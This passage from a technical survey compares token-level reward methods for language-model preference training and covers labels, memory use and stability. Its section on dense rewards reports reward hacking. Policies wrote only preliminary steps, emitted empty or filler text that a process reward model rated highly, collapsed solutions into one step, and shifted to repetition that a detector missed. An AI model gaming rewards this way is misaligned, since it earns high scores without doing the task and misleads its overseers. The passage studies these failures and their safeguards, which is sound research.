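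They also construct a case with three responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third, and the data contain only a preference for the first over the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second response has probability 0, so DPO may give the third a probability of 0.9. PPO can't do this because the KL penalty is infinite for a response that the reference model never produces. But a real language model gives every response some probability, so the penalty only discourages unfamiliar text. RTO takes its token rewards from a DPO model, so it could inherit DPO's errors on such text.

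Evaluating with a second reward model, as Xu and colleagues did, catches errors specific to the first one but may miss errors that both learned from similar data. In RED's run with Llama 3 8B on Nectar, the reward rose but GPT-4's evaluation hardly changed, which shows why a separate judge is useful.

Of the papers in the table, only those on fine-grained feedback, TLCR and MA-RLHF are known to have used human raters, on at most 200 prompts per task. Only the papers on Inverse-Q*, RED and fine-grained feedback are known to include a safety test.

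An easy safety test may leave a token-level method no room to improve on PPO. On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, Xu and colleagues used ordinary PPO to raise the share of safe responses from 52.1% to 99.5%, as scored by the dataset's own evaluation models. Several rounds of DPO reached 99.9%, but the safety rate alone would not show that DPO's helpfulness score was −2.96, compared with 1.69 for PPO.

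### Three kinds of sample efficiency

"Sample efficiency" can mean using fewer preference labels, fewer sampled responses or less computation, and a method can reduce one of these by using more of another.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained policies on mathematics problems with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, and compared this with rewarding only the final answer. Training with step rewards took about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. Each training step used 512 sampled solutions, so this saved a lot of sampling. But the process reward model was trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the individual steps of solutions, so human labels replaced some of the sampling. The method also ran a 7B reward model over every solution, so the reduction in training steps doesn't show how much computation it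 saved overall.

The same distinction applies to preferences:

| Method | Preference labels | Sampled responses | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTO | Same pairs as PPO | About one eighth to match PPO | DPO training and one more pass per response |
| Inverse-Q* | None | About 3,000 in total | Two passes of the original model per response |
| RED | Same as PPO | No clear saving reported | Almost none |
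| SCAR | Same as PPO | More reward for the same number | Many reward-model calls per response |
| TLCR | Pairs plus GPT-4's edits | No clear saving reported | Training of a discriminator |
| RLOO | Same as PPO | Several per prompt | No critic to train |

It's unclear whether RTO's figure of one eighth also applies to preference labels. PPO already saves labels in one sense. Xu and colleagues point out that it can train on prompts with no labelled responses, whereas ordinary DPO needs a preference pair for each prompt.

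### Models in memory

The number of models gives a poor estimate of memory use, because a model in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. Kazemnejad and colleagues' figure of 112 GB for a 7B critic is 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A frozen model needs only its weights, at about 2 bytes per parameter. The table applies these rates to an 8B policy and assumes the other models are also 8B unless marked. It excludes the memory for the text being processed.

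| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ABC, RED, SCAR or segment rewards | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 288 |
| PPO with small helpers | Policy, 1B critic | Reference, 1B reward model | 162 |
| RTO | Policy, 1B critic | Reference, DPO model, 1B reward model | 178 |
| RLOO or GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward model | 160 |
| Inverse-Q* | Policy | Original model | 144 |

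RTO keeps one more model in memory than PPO but uses about 110 GB less, entirely because its critic and reward model are small. PPO with a critic and reward model of the same size would use slightly less memory than RTO, so the token rewards don't save memory. Three separate reward models, as in fine-grained feedback, would add 32 GB to PPO at this scale. A 70B reward model like Q-RM's uses about 140 GB by itself.

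On mathematics, Cheng and colleagues found that adding a critic made the forward and backward passes take about 30% longer. The run with a critic improved a little more slowly than the others but was slightly more stable over the last 50 steps.

### How a policy exploits dense rewards

A method can score higher than PPO and still be more likely to collapse during training. The evidence on stability is mixed. ABC and splitting the reward equally across tokens both kept training stable on long film reviews where PPO faltered, but Chen and colleagues saw token-level methods collapse at high learning rates. A claim about stability requires counting failures over many seeds and settings, which few of these papers do.

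Dense rewards also create a risk that a policy will collect more reward by repeating or lengthening whatever earns it. Cheng and colleagues traced this in one of their training examples, a wrong solution with three steps of preliminary thinking and six of calculation. The table shows each step's reward and the resulting advantages, without the baseline or the KL penalty. The last row shows the same rewards under the setting they used in training.

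| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Advantage, sum of rewards | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Advantage, soft minimum, $\tau=1$ | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| Advantage, soft minimum, $\tau=0.1$ | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.66 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

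With the usual sum, training makes the thinking steps more likely and the calculation less likely, even though the answer is wrong. The policy learned to write only the thinking, without ever solving the problem.

Cheng and colleagues' remedy is to value a solution by its worst step. They multiply each reward by a weight that is larger for lower rewards:

$$r_i^*=\frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\,r_i$$

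As $\tau$ approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its reward. Every step up to and including that one has the same negative advantage, and the later steps have none. Adding good steps no longer raises the total.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the runs that summed rewards collapsed at step 25. By step 80 they averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, against 39.5 for the starting model. Runs that used the minimum instead of the sum remained stable for over 200 steps, and the best checkpoint trained on process rewards alone averaged 49.3.

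However, the minimum doesn't remove the incentive to stop early. In the example, the three thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, while the whole solution has a minimum of −0.70. All the runs that used only process rewards eventually failed in a related way, at step 270 in the main experiment. The policy produced "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and the process reward model scored this highly because it processes text from left to right and can't account for the fact that no solution follows.

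Preference training has a similar problem with unfinished responses. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) presents SCAR as the solution, but the blanked-out text SCAR uses is also unfamiliar to a reward model.

A third exploit came from the baseline. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average reward per step from every step, solutions with many steps lost more total reward than solutions with few. If the average is 0.05, a ten-step solution loses 0.5 and a one-step solution loses 0.05. The policy learned to put the whole solution into one step. Calculating the baseline per token and dividing by the maximum length instead of the actual length fixed this.

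### Safeguards and their limits

The most effective safeguard in *Stop Summation* was a small amount of reliable feedback. Cheng and colleagues kept the process rewards on all 8,000 problems and supplied known answers for about 800, so that a program could check the policy's solutions to those. This prevented the collapse into empty responses in the main runs and raised the benchmark average from 49.3 to 53.3. But almost all of that 4-point gain came from AMC23, a contest with 40 problems, and the average gain on the other four benchmarks was only 0.6 points. With two other starting models, the gains were 2.0 and 3.0 points.

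Checking the final answers didn't prevent every failure. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B and doubled process rewards, some long, repetitive solutions ended with the right answer and received the full reward. The policy began to produce similar solutions at step 361, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving zero reward to solutions that a repetition detector flagged helped little, because the policy shifted to kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

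Open-ended preferences have no answer key, so developers need other safeguards, such as RTO's score for the whole response, Yin and colleagues' normalisation or potential-based shaping. Of these, only shaping ensures that a policy can't collect extra token rewards by repeating text, and it still depends on a good score for the finished response. No test of these safeguards on preferences has been as long or as detailed as the one on mathematics.

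### When token weights lose their information

Dense signals can also fail because they carry little information about which tokens matter. In *ARCA*, Lafuente-Mercado (2026) argues that this happens with LoRA, a popular technique that saves memory by freezing a model and training a small set of added weights called an adapter. Because the adapter can change the model only a little, differences between the trained and original models' token probabilities may be too small or irregular to show which tokens deserve credit.

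The experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO and divided each response's advantage among its tokens with weights that sum to one. Three sets of weights came from the model's output probabilities: how unlikely the token was, how much it reduced uncertainty about the next one, and how far its probability had moved from the original model's. ARCA instead measures how much the adapter changes the model's internal representation at each token. To measure how widely a method spreads credit over $T$ tokens, Lafuente-Mercado uses the effective share

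$$\frac{1}{T\sum_t w_t^2}$$

which is 1 for equal weights and 0.05 if five tokens in 100 share all the credit.

| Weights | Effective share of tokens | Accuracy, one answer (%) | Solved in four tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.000 | 62.0 | 67.5 |
| Unlikely tokens | 0.052 | 52.0 | 65.0 |
| Reduced uncertainty | 0.073 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Change from original model | 0.055 | 56.5 | 67.0 |
| ARCA | 0.334 | 59.0 | 68.0 |

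The three probability-based signals put nearly all the credit on about 5–7% of the tokens, and ARCA spread it much more widely. But ARCA was no more accurate than equal weights, and one of the concentrated signals led to the most problems solved in four tries. With 200 test problems and one seed, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

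The results also don't establish that LoRA caused the concentration, because the experiment has no run that trained the whole model. A language model gives most tokens it writes a probability close to 1, so weights based on unlikely tokens would probably concentrate without LoRA too. The theory allows either very flat or very concentrated weights, which makes it hard to disprove.

The practical concern still seems reasonable, especially since some self-distillation scores also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a developer who uses LoRA to train the DPO model behind RTO's rewards can't assume that its log-ratios will be as useful as those of a fully fine-tuned model. The effective share is easy to monitor during training, but it only measures how widely credit is spread. Equal weights get the maximum of 1, even though they don't show which token was responsible.
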